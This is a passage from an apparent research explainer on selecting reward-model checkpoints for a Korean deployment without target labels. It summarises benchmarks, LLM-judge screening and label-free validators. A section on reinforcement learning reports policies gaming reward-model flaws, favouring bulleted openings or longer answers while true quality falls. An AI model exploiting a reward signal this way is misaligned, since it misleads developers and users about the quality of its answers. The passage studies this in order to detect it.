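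In one of their examples, judges 1 and 3 cast the same vote about 93% of the time, whatever the correct label. Suppose judge 1 votes 0 while judges 2 and 3 vote 1. This combination is rare under either label, but it is 25 times rarer when the correct label is 1 than when it is 0. If both labels are equally common, the probability that the correct label is 1 is therefore about 4%. A rule that assumes the judges vote independently given the label puts it at 97%, even if it uses each judge's correct voting rates.

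Adding more judges won't necessarily fix this. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the independence rule can make a constant share of errors however large the panel, even when every judge is better than chance. In their construction, the judges' votes depend strongly on one another under one label, and sometimes nearly all of them are wrong together. The independence rule then treats the near-unanimous vote as decisive.

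They tested their method on six language models judging relevance, toxicity and the correctness of summaries. All the methods estimated their parameters from unlabelled data. The table gives average accuracy over 20 trials.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ising, dependence varies by label | 90% | 79% | 68% |
| Ising, same dependence for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
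| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Simple majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |

The team could use such a model to infer Korean labels and then score its checkpoints against them. But the most successful version has no advantage when preference pairs are in random order. Swapping the two responses reverses both the correct label and every vote, so the dependence between models must be the same for both labels. The best rule is then a weighted vote, as in the second row. A full model of 40 checkpoints would also need 780 numbers to describe their dependence.

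More fundamentally, the hidden variable may not be what users prefer. If every checkpoint favours longer answers, a model that explains their votes well may treat "is longer" as the correct label. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking the results on a small labelled set, among other tests. They also note that their theory assumes the correct parameters, and that they haven't proved their fitting algorithm finds them.

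### Screening judges before experts grade

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues describe a pipeline in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (October 2026) that uses agreement more modestly, to narrow down a list of judges and models before experts spend time on them. In the trial run, five judges scored two small language models that coach dental hygiene students. Three judges ran on local hardware, and two were commercial models, which the researchers call hosted judges. Each judge rated every response on seven measures, such as correctness and safety.

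| Stage | What it checks | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the measures | What the application needs, and which parts a judge can score | Keep a measure only if a rubric can define it |
| 2. Audit the scores | Missing, off-scale, duplicated or constant scores | Repair, rerun or flag them |
| 3. Compare with hosted judges | Whether local judges agree with the hosted ones as well as the hosted ones agree with each other | Keep a judge if there is no detectable difference on at least four of the seven measures |
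| 4. Test for bias | Whether a judge favors its own model family or the source of the training data | Flag a clear difference from a control judge in the expected direction |
| 5. Test the decision | Whether the choice of coaching model depends on the judge or on how the researchers handle the data | Accept a difference if both remaining local judges and at least one hosted judge clearly show it and no judge clearly contradicts it |
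| 6. Compare with experts | Whether judges agree with experts who grade independently | Keep a judge if it agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other |

Two of the three local judges passed the third stage, each matching the hosted judges on six measures. This standard was fairly easy to meet, because the hosted judges' rankings of the responses correlated with each other at only 0.34 for safety and 0.58 for correctness. DeShong and colleagues also point out that finding no detectable difference doesn't mean the judges were equivalent. No judge met the criterion for bias. No measure clearly separated the two coaching models, although one led in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and measure.

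DeShong and colleagues say that stages 2 to 5 don't validate the accuracy of any judge or coaching model, because judges can share a bias and agree on wrong answers. They proposed the sixth stage but didn't carry it out. A language model also wrote the training data and reference answers, and no dental expert checked them, so the scores can't show whether the coaching is clinically correct or suitable for students.

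The expert stage matters because agreement between judges can't show whether a judge that disagrees with the rest is wrong. In one case, a hosted judge flagged 39 responses for invented claims when none of the other four judges did. It might have been too strict, or it might have caught errors that the others missed. Ranking the judges by agreement would count those flags against it either way. *Who Judges the Judge?* avoids this problem by training a model to predict when each judge will agree with human experts, but that requires human scores.

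The team could adapt several of these checks. DeShong and colleagues compare rankings of responses to many prompts, but a reward model's baseline can vary between prompts, so the team should only compare the models' choices between responses to the same prompt. It could also cut some Korean answers off halfway and check that their scores fall. In the dental study, one hosted judge rated cut-off answers as slightly more complete than the others, a warning sign the researchers could spot without expert labels.

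## Selecting by public benchmark rank

The team could also set aside its 40 checkpoints and download whichever reward model tops a public leaderboard. This is another validator, since it requires no Korean labels. It relies instead on the benchmark's labels and on the assumption that a model that does well on them will also do well in the team's system.

### How RewardBench 2 works

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder successor to RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark for reward models. The new benchmark contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores four responses to each prompt and passes if the one correct response gets the highest score. A model that scores at random passes 25% of the time.

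| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a slightly different one |
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree that it is accurate |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as written rules require |
| Math | 183 | Its answer is right, as checked by hand |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter u |
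| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers, all of which should beat every wrong one |

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so the domain in the last row, with 102 prompts, counts as much as the domain in the first, with 495. For the leading model, sampling error alone is about one point. In the published results, the models in eighth to fifteenth place span only 1.4 points, so their order is partly due to chance.

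Malik and colleagues chose questions with right and wrong answers to avoid building in subjective preferences. A high rank is therefore evidence that a model detects factual mistakes and failures to follow instructions. It is very weak evidence that the model can judge what tone or length Korean users like.

Developers can also tune their models to a leaderboard. The leading models on the first RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on the second. The two scores also agreed less closely for other developers' models than for those Malik and colleagues trained, which may mean that some developers had tuned theirs to the first version.

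### Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts results in both main uses of a reward model. For best-of-N sampling, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer per question. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of the chosen answers. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got more of the 16 answers right, which left a reward model less room to improve accuracy.

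For reinforcement learning, they used 17 reward models to train the same language model, called the policy, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, preference data matching the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
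| Tulu base, other preference data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at choosing among 16 answers. But the policy trained with it reached only 54.5, barely above the starting point. The best policy, at 60.7, was trained with a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark. Selecting by rank would therefore have produced a policy 6.2 points below the best, while picking a reward model at random would have produced one 3.6 points below on average.

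The correlation between benchmark score and policy score is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three trained on reversed labels. For the remaining 14, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 results is 0.66. Among the nine models in the first row, benchmark scores differ by 19 points and policy scores by only 1.2, and the two are almost unrelated, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that a worse reward model trains a better policy.

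Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should start from the same lineage as the policy, but in their experiments the base that matched the policy scored lower on the benchmark. With the same preference data, their best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, and their best one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.2. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) also reports large differences in performance from changing only the base. So a leaderboard partly ranks base models, and the base that scores highest may be the wrong one for the team's policy.

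The evidence for the lineage effect is thin because it comes from three Llama-based reward models and a single starting policy, and nobody tested the reverse by training a Llama policy with Tulu-based reward models. But switching to another leaderboard wouldn't have avoided the problem, because scores on four other benchmarks correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.89 to 0.97 across the 17 reward models.

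Even for best-of-N sampling, 0.87 may be somewhat high. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), cites an earlier study in which benchmarks such as the first RewardBench had rank correlations between −0.4 and 0.4 with best-of-N results. The survey also compares six process reward models, which score each step of a solution. One with middling benchmark accuracy came first in four of six tests where the reward models guided a language model to an answer.

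### When preferences, prompts or responses change

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is closer to the team's problem because it tests whether a reward model can adapt to different tastes. Each of its 1,097 instances has four responses to the same question, which differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the best choice. For example, if the question is what armed robbery means, the terse, formal response is best when the prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and the long, casual one is best when it asks for a talk to teenagers.

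Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. A much larger language model, asked to rank the responses, had the highest best-of-N accuracy, picking the right response out of four 49.27% of the time. Skywork scored almost as high, at 49.16%, and was far more consistent. Across three wordings of the same prompt, it gave the same ranking in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for the larger model.

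Results also varied by domain. The second model in this table is a general language model used as a judge.

| | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, pairwise | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, best of four | 56.1% | 45.2% | 42.0% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pairwise | 70.9% | 62.4% | 65.7% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, best of four | 50.0% | 36.9% | 41.8% | 46.3% |

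The two models have nearly the same pairwise accuracy on reasoning but differ by more than 5 points on writing, so their overall rank matters more for a writing product than for a reasoning product.

The top model in the RewardBench 2 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had a pairwise accuracy of 67.99% on RMGAP. Choosing it by rank would therefore have meant 2.0 points less accuracy on RMGAP than choosing its Qwen-based sibling, which was 5.7 points behind on RewardBench 2. This difference is small, but RMGAP may be easier than a real launch. User preferences are explicit in its prompts, while Korean users may leave theirs unstated. Language models also wrote the prompts and responses, all in English.

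*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests individual interests instead of style. In each pair, one response covers what a particular user cares about and the other avoids it, although human raters gave both high marks for general quality. No model scored above 75.94% in any of the three domains. The RewardBench 2 leader trailed an older reward model, internlm2-7b-reward, by 4.7 points on lifestyle questions and 3.1 on society and culture.

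Changes to the text itself can also lower accuracy. When LeVine and colleagues tested translated text, translating the responses lowered accuracy more than translating the prompts. Even random prompts lowered it less than they expected, which suggests that the reward model made limited use of the prompt. They tested only one model, from 2023, so newer ones may behave differently.

*Generalization Analogies* (2023) covers 69 distribution shifts. Reward models built on LLaMA, an early open language model, did remarkably well on the extreme shifts, partly because they scored low-perplexity text higher, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. This shortcut works only where predictable answers are also good ones. On six of 15 shifts chosen to expose particular failures, even the better training methods performed close to or below chance.

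Reward models vary in how well they handle new subjects. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which a process reward model trained on math remained useful for physics and chemistry but did much worse on psychology and history. Other models trained on easy math problems still helped with hard ones, improving on a simple majority vote by 8–10%.

### How training finds a reward model's errors

All these benchmarks use a fixed set of responses, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the responses the reward model has to score. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to answers that open with a bulleted summary, regardless of what follows. If 2% of ordinary answers open that way, only about 4% of benchmark pairs contain exactly one such answer, so the flaw can lower pairwise accuracy by at most 4 points.

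In best-of-N sampling, an answer with a summary wins whenever there is at least one among the N. The probability of that is

1 − 0.98^N,

which is 8% for N = 4, 28% for N = 16 and 99% for N = 256. Reinforcement learning can go further, because each update makes the rewarded opening more common. PPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which slows this down but doesn't correct the reward.

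The result is over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded a clear case in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on medical questions, using a cheap language model to score its answers against a written list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on a separate set of medical questions and graded its answers with both the cheap judge and a stronger one from another company.

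Both scores rose at first. At about step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had dropped 21.5 points by step 600. A team that picked its policy checkpoint by the training judge's score would have kept training long after the answers started getting worse.

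The stronger judge could be wrong too. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge can't make one score fall while the other rises, but an error that changes with the policy could. Their reward came from a language model with a checklist, not a model trained on preference pairs, but earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall with trained reward models.

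Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by randomly leaving out 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick was rewarded every time. Over steps 400 to 600, the 50% version raised the stronger judge's average score by 2.0 points on medicine and 7.0 on science. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak.

### What predicts the trained policy better

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved only with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

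The two models differed in how often they made the right choice for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it had bullet points. On HelpSteer3 pairs, RRM-32B did this in 59% of its correct choices and Qwen3-14B in 40%. Lai and colleagues then counted a choice as correct only if the reason also matched a reference explanation. This stricter score correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The comparison covers only a handful of reward models, and one collapsed policy could strongly affect the correlations. The stricter score also can't be computed for reward models that output only a number.

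*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing a reward model by freezing it and training a small classifier on its internal features to predict six properties of a response, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. The paper reports that the classifier's accuracy correlates strongly with results after PPO. Ma and colleagues also report that their personalized benchmark predicts both best-of-N and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks do, when the policy is judged by the same kind of personal criteria.

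Size seems to help as well. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), larger reward models trained better policies, although models with higher RewardBench scores didn't always do so. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but its answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

Most of these measures require labels, but reward variance, which Liu and colleagues also discuss, does not. It measures how much a reward model's scores differ among the current policy's answers to the same prompt. If the scores barely differ, training is likely to be slow, even if the reward model ranks the answers accurately. The team could measure reward variance on its Korean prompts after putting all the checkpoints' scores on a common scale, since multiplying the rewards by ten would otherwise inflate it. High variance could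 still come from a model that scores wrong answers well above right ones.

### Using a rank for Korean

A public rank is good enough to rule out weak candidates. If the team wants a reward model for best-of-N sampling, and its Korean questions resemble the benchmark's, a ten-point lead on RewardBench 2 is a sensible reason to prefer one model over another, but a one-point lead is not. The score for the most relevant domain, such as factuality for an assistant that mostly answers questions about tax forms, may be more useful than the average.

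For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-ranking model instead of downloading the model. The team would train a new reward model, starting from a model in its own policy's lineage and using prompts like those it will use in reinforcement learning. It would then have to choose a checkpoint again. Running RewardBench 2 on the 40 checkpoints would give the team another English accuracy score for each, which is useful for Korean only if checkpoints that are more accurate in English are also more accurate in Korean.

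## How well label-free selection has worked in large tests

The team now has more than a dozen validators to choose from and can compare their records in past tests. Several research groups have tested validators on thousands of trained models, checking each choice against target labels hidden from the validators. All the large tests used classifiers, mostly for images, and none used reward models. In the newest test, the best single validator chose models that were on average only 0.4 points more accurate than a source-only model.

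### Published gains that relied on target labels

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) examined how 49 conference papers on adapting image classifiers had selected their models. Of the 35 papers with official code, 33 selected models at least partly by accuracy on target labels, although their methods were meant to work without them. Six papers named reverse validation, importance-weighted cross-validation or DEV as their selection method, but the code for five of them used target labels instead.

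The researchers then retrained algorithms from 20 papers, giving each the same hyperparameter budget. Much of the reported progress disappeared, even with oracle selection. On Office-Home, papers from 2021 reported an average lead of 32.5 points over the source-only model on the task where the lead was largest. In the new runs, the largest lead was 12.7 points.

Musgrave and colleagues next had validators choose among all the algorithms' models at once, on 11 tasks. On every task, DEV and soft neighborhood density (SND) chose a model no more accurate than random guessing. The team then discarded all models whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's. After this cut, DEV's choices averaged 67.5% accuracy and InfoMax's 68.7%, compared with about 82.5% for the oracle. SND's choices were still no better than chance on any task. On most tasks, poor selection lowered accuracy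 by more than the best algorithms had raised it over DANN, an early adaptation method.

So requiring a minimum source accuracy, as suggested earlier for the team's English labels, can prevent some disastrous choices, but it leaves a large selection gap.

### Why a high rank correlation can select a bad model

In a 2022 study, Musgrave and colleagues compared validators on 1,000,000 checkpoints. They ran ten adaptation algorithms on 31 image tasks, with 100 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm and 20 checkpoints per run. They judged each validator by how well its scores ranked the checkpoints by target accuracy.

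The usual measure of this is Spearman's rank correlation. For n checkpoints without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a checkpoint's rank by validator score and its rank by target accuracy. The result is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

This measure counts every checkpoint equally, but the team will deploy only the one with the highest score. Suppose a validator puts 39 of the team's 40 checkpoints in the correct order but gives the worst one the highest score, so the team deploys it. Then 39 checkpoints are one rank off and the worst is 39 ranks off, so Σd² is 1,560 and ρ is 0.85. With 1,000 checkpoints, the same mistake would leave ρ at 0.99.

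Musgrave and colleagues therefore used a weighted rank correlation, which gives more weight to checkpoints near the top of either order. If the best checkpoint has rank n and the worst has rank 1, the weight of checkpoint i is

w_i = max(validator rank / n, accuracy rank / n)².

The correlation is then

Σ w_i(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ w_i(x_i − x̄)² × Σ w_i(y_i − ȳ)²).

Here x_i is the total weight of checkpoint i and all checkpoints that score lower on the validator, y_i is the corresponding total for target accuracy, and x̄ and ȳ are weighted averages. In one Office-Home task, entropy had an ordinary correlation of 0.85 but a weighted one of only 0.25, because models with accuracies from 40% to 70% had nearly the same entropy.

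The weighted version reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the example with 40 checkpoints, it is still about 0.64, which looks respectable even though the validator picked the worst checkpoint. The selection gap measures the outcome directly but is noisier because it depends on a single choice per task, so a good benchmark should report both measures.

### Different tests have different winners

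In the 2022 study, source accuracy had the highest average weighted correlation for six of the ten algorithms. SND did consistently worse than every other validator. The best results came from using ClassAMI, which compares predictions with clusters, to select models trained with three algorithms that encourage confident and varied predictions. These models were only 2.3 to 2.7 points less accurate than the oracle's.

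Musgrave and colleagues left one task out of that ranking because its results were so unusual. The task was to adapt a classifier of handwritten digits to digits on colored backgrounds. Without adaptation, the classifier was right 57.6% of the time. The same three pairings that had done best on the other tasks produced accuracies of 49.9%, 24.8% and 22.0%, so following the study's recommendation on a task like this would have made the classifier worse.

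Source accuracy failed in a different way on DomainNet126, a set of photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. It ranked most checkpoints in roughly the right order, but it gave the top score to the model from before adaptation. For DANN, selecting by source accuracy gave an average accuracy of 50.3%, compared with the oracle's 57.2%.

Ericsson and colleagues tested 15 validators on 21 shifts between image domains, using six adaptation algorithms. The table shows some of their results, averaged over the algorithms and shifts.

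| Validator | Correlation with target accuracy | Accuracy of selected models |
|---|---|---|
| V-measure | 0.65 | 66.3% |
| ClassAMI | 0.62 | 66.3% |
| Source accuracy | 0.50 | 65.6% |
| InfoMax | 0.36 | 64.5% |
| Entropy | 0.30 | 62.1% |
| SND | −0.15 | 34.5% |
| Calinski–Harabasz index | −0.60 | 25.9% |
| Oracle | | 69.9% |

The Calinski–Harabasz index measures how compact and well separated the clusters are, and the models it selected were far less accurate than the source-only model, which scored 63.5%. V-measure did best overall. With the most accurate adaptation algorithm, it selected models with an average accuracy of 69.7%, which closed 70% of the gap between the source-only model and the oracle's 72.4%. This is a success for label-free selection, though selecting by source accuracy reached 69.1% with the same algorithm.

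Ericsson and colleagues also found that the best validators worked better on target data that the models hadn't adapted to. If the team uses some of its Korean prompts for adaptation, it should set others aside for the validator.

Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, tested 51 shifts across images, text, tables and biomedical data. They mostly tested 20 older methods, which reweight or transform the data and then train a simple classifier such as logistic regression. They also tested three deep-learning methods, but only on images and brain signals. Label-free selection again did clearly worse than selection with target labels. For each adaptation method, they used the validator that gave it the highest average target accuracy on the real datasets. A new deployment couldn't do that, so their results for each method are probably somewhat optimistic.

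### Choosing a collapsed model

A cautious developer might include the source-only model among the candidates, expecting a validator to select it if adaptation goes wrong. Ericsson and colleagues tried this with three algorithms that adapt a trained model using only target data. On Office-Home, a 65-class task where random guessing is right about 1.5% of the time, the source-only model was 56.5% accurate.

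With one of the algorithms, entropy selected models with an average accuracy of 4.8%, and four clustering scores selected models that averaged below 2%. The source-only model was available each time, but these validators scored the collapsed models higher. V-measure selected models with an average accuracy of 61.3%, although its correlation with target accuracy was only 0.09 in this setting. A validator's correlation with accuracy doesn't determine whether it will select a good model.

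Results were mixed when models had to adapt to each batch of test images separately. One validator, RankMe, estimates how many independent directions a model's features use. When it selected settings for the TENT algorithm, accuracy reached 84.1% on small photographs with artificial damage such as noise or fog, close to the oracle's 84.8%. For another algorithm on Office-Home, RankMe selected a model with 20.5% accuracy, even though the pool included the source-only model, at 57.0%.

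### The 2026 test on medical images

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, tested the whole process a hospital would go through, including the choice of adaptation algorithm. Their eleven scenarios involved detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, pneumonia in chest X-rays and glaucoma in retinal images, each time on data from a different source or type of scanner. They ran ten adaptation algorithms at three strengths each and saved 50 checkpoints per run. They repeated this over several data splits or random seeds and used the resulting models, over 80,000 in total, to compare 13 validators.

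Every task had two classes, as preference pairs do. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on each class, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Model | Mean target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on target labels | 87.5% |
| Oracle's choice from all algorithms | 84.5% |
| Choice of the best validator in each scenario | 78.2% |
| Choice of DEVN, the best single validator | 74.2% |
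| Source-only, with the checkpoint chosen by source error | 73.8% |
| Choice of entropy, the worst single validator | 54.1% |

The last three rows are averages of the results Xiong and colleagues published for each scenario. The oracle's result shows that adaptation usually produced a good model, but that model was hard to find. The 78.2% comes from using target labels to pick the best validator for each scenario, which a hospital without labels couldn't do. Always using DEVN, the variant of DEV with rescaled weights, would have left a selection gap of 10.3 points. Picking one of the 13 validators at random would have given an average of 69.4%, 4.4 points worse than not adapting at all.

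The average also hides large gains and losses. Adapting from one collection of chest X-rays to another and selecting with DEVN raised accuracy from 66.8% to 79.5%. Doing the same in the opposite direction lowered accuracy from 68.6% to 54.7%.

At least seven of the 13 validators came first in one scenario or another. Importance-weighted cross-validation was the best in one brain-scan scenario, at 84.8%, and the worst in one of the chest X-ray scenarios, at 58.2%. To find out which validator is best for a new domain, the hospital would have to measure the target accuracy of the models they select, which requires the labels it lacks. Otherwise, it can only rely on results from other domains and assume that its own shift resembles theirs.

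Part of the gap may be luck, because the brain-scan validation sets had only about 100 scans and the oracle picked the highest score among more than 1,000 candidates, which probably inflated its accuracy there. But small samples can't explain most of the gap, since DEVN's was slightly larger on the chest and retinal images, whose datasets were much bigger. The gap also persisted when the researchers repeated one chest X-ray scenario with four network designs, with even the best validator 6.1 to 10.6 points behind the oracle.

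### Why comparisons across recipes fail

Validators ranked checkpoints from a single algorithm better than checkpoints pooled across algorithms. In one brain-scan scenario, source error had a rank correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy among one algorithm's checkpoints. When Xiong and colleagues pooled the ten best-scoring checkpoints from each algorithm, the correlation fell to −0.04. The drop is partly due to keeping only the top checkpoints, since a narrower range of scores usually weakens a correlation, but those are the checkpoints a developer has to choose between. Most of the other validators also had weak or negative correlations when the checkpoints were pooled.

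A likely reason is that training algorithms affect a validator's scores in ways largely unrelated to accuracy. For example, if the team adapts its reward models by training them to be confident on Korean pairs and then selects by average confidence, a high score may reflect that training rather than accuracy.

| Recipe | Confidence of three checkpoints | Korean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70%, 72%, 74% | 68%, 70%, 72% |
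| Unsupervised adaptation | 85%, 88%, 91% | 63%, 65%, 67% |

Within each recipe, ranking the checkpoints by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so both correlations are 1. Across all six checkpoints, the correlation is −0.54, and the team selects one that is 5 points less accurate than the best. The adaptation recipe raised confidence without raising accuracy.

Comparing only models trained with the same algorithm doesn't always make a validator reliable. On one pair of retinal image types, the nuclear-norm validator had a correlation of 0.88 with target accuracy for one algorithm and −0.42 for another. ClassAMI's correlation for a single algorithm was 0.53 on brain scans and −0.51 on retinal images.

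### Combining validators, or labelling a few examples

Since no validator was reliable on its own, Xiong and colleagues combined all 13. Each validator chose one checkpoint from every algorithm, and the researchers averaged the predictions of the chosen checkpoints. This ensemble had a mean accuracy of 78.0%, which is 3.8 points better than DEVN and almost equal to the mean from using the best validator in each scenario. It beat that best validator in eight of the eleven scenarios. In one chest X-ray scenario, the ensemble included many poor checkpoints and reached only 55.1%, while the oracle's choice reached 82.9%. The ensemble also takes a lot of computation, because a hospital would have to run up to 117 models on every image.

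The same group had already proposed a version that needs less compute in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026). It builds the same kind of ensemble but uses it only as a reference, and deploys the single checkpoint that agrees with it most. Across seven scenarios, the selected models averaged 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for DEVN and 90.8% for the oracle. Averaging all the checkpoints, without using validators to choose among them, gave 83.0%. This method, which is close to ensemble-based validation (EnsV), also beat every individual validator on average.

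These are the most encouraging results for choosing between algorithms without labels. Agreement did better than any single validator, and still did so with algorithms or checkpoints removed at random. But the seven scenarios didn't include the one where the later ensemble failed, or either of the retinal ones, where most validators did badly. Both papers also come from the same group and share most of their data.

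In the later study, the researchers also tried selecting by accuracy on a few labelled target examples. They labelled 5 to 25 brain scans, or 1% to 5% of the images in the other scenarios. Mean accuracy rose from 74.8% with the smallest budget to 79.5% with the largest, higher than the ensemble or the best validator in each scenario. On brain scans, selecting with five labels gave an average accuracy of 79.0%, below DEVN's 83.1%. The 25-label result may be a little too high, because the labelled scans came from the same set of about 100 that the researchers used to measure accuracy.

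### What carries over to reward models

No one seems to have tested label-free selection directly. A direct test would train reward models with several recipes, collect new preferences from target users and measure each validator's selection gap. The closest recent work addresses a different problem, training reward models without labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that the benchmark rank of reward models for images and text did not predict which models were most useful for best-of-N sampling. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise concludes that accuracy is an incomplete guide to usefulness. So even a validator that always found the most accurate checkpoint might not find the one that leads to the best answers.

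The percentages from the image tests shouldn't be applied to reward models. The size of a selection gap depends on how much the candidates differ, and the team's 40 checkpoints may differ less from one another than the hundreds or thousands of candidates in these studies. The checkpoints also start from language models that may already be able to process some Korean, while Xiong and colleagues trained their brain-scan classifiers from scratch.

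In other ways, the team's problem is harder. Validators can't detect concept shift, and these tests involved little or none, because a scan that shows pneumonia in one hospital also shows it in another. InfoMax also averaged 71.5% in the medical tests, far above entropy's 54.1%, because it rewards varied predictions. It would lose that advantage on preference pairs judged in both orders, where it ranks checkpoints exactly as entropy does.

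In entropy's four worst failures on medical images, the models it selected had a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is what a model would score if it put every image in the same class. A reward model can't make the equivalent mistake of preferring the first response in every pair if it is given each pair in both orders. But it could confidently prefer the longer response every time, and entropy would favor it because of that confidence.

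The most useful lesson for the team is to be wary of comparing its three recipes with a single score. It would be safer to choose a checkpoint within each recipe first and keep the best ERM checkpoint as the default. Agreement between the recipes could then be some evidence for switching to another, provided the models don't all share the same bias. If the models disagree on many Korean pairs, it would be sensible to label those pairs first.

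## What a small number of target labels adds

With a few hundred Korean labels, a team can choose between two checkpoints and detect concept shift, which no validator can detect. In the medical-imaging tests, selecting with a small set of target labels beat each individual validator on average. The number of labels a team needs depends mostly on how often its candidates disagree.

### How many labels settle a choice

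Suppose checkpoints A and B choose different responses in 20% of Korean pairs, and B is 4 percentage points more accurate. Score each pair +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.04, which is B's lead in accuracy. Because the checkpoints disagree on 20% of pairs, B alone is right on 12% of all pairs and A alone on 8%.

The variance of a score is the average of its square minus the square of its average, or 0.20 − 0.04² ≈ 0.20. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.447, and the standard error of the average over n random pairs is about 0.447/√n.

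A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed lead is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% power), the true lead has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. Solving 0.04 = 2.80 × 0.447/√n gives

n = (2.80 × 0.447 / 0.04)² ≈ 980 pairs.

The team needs to label only the examples where the checkpoints disagree, about 196 of the 980. Where they agree, the score is 0 whatever the label. B is right on about 60% of the disagreements.

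If the lead is 2 points and the checkpoints still disagree on 20% of pairs, both numbers quadruple, to about 3,920 pairs and 780 labels. But checkpoints with similar accuracies may disagree less often. With a 2-point lead and 10% disagreement, the team needs 1,960 pairs but again only 196 labels, because B still wins 60% of the disagreements.

Testing both checkpoints on the same pairs can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If their accuracies were 66% and 70%, detecting the difference with a separate random sample for each would take about 2,130 labels per checkpoint. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends paired comparisons because they cancel the noise that the candidates share.

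With three finalists, one from each recipe, the team might compare the default ERM checkpoint with each of the other two. Halving the significance level for each test, because there are two, raises the requirement to about 1,190 pairs. If any two finalists disagree on 20% of pairs, all three agree on 70%. Only the remaining 30% need labels, so about 360 labels are enough for both comparisons.

A team that has to launch something may not need a statistically significant result. If it labels 50 disagreements between A and B and picks whichever wins more of them, tossing a coin if they tie, it picks the better one about 92% of the time.

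Labels on disagreements don't show how good either checkpoint is, and both could be close to chance. A separate random sample of 200 labelled pairs would measure each checkpoint's accuracy with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

### Letting the candidates choose what to label

With 40 checkpoints, some pairs are more informative than others. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* introduces CODA, a method for classifiers that decides which example a person should label next. It works as follows:

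1. Give each example a provisional label from the ensemble of all the candidates, as EnsV does.
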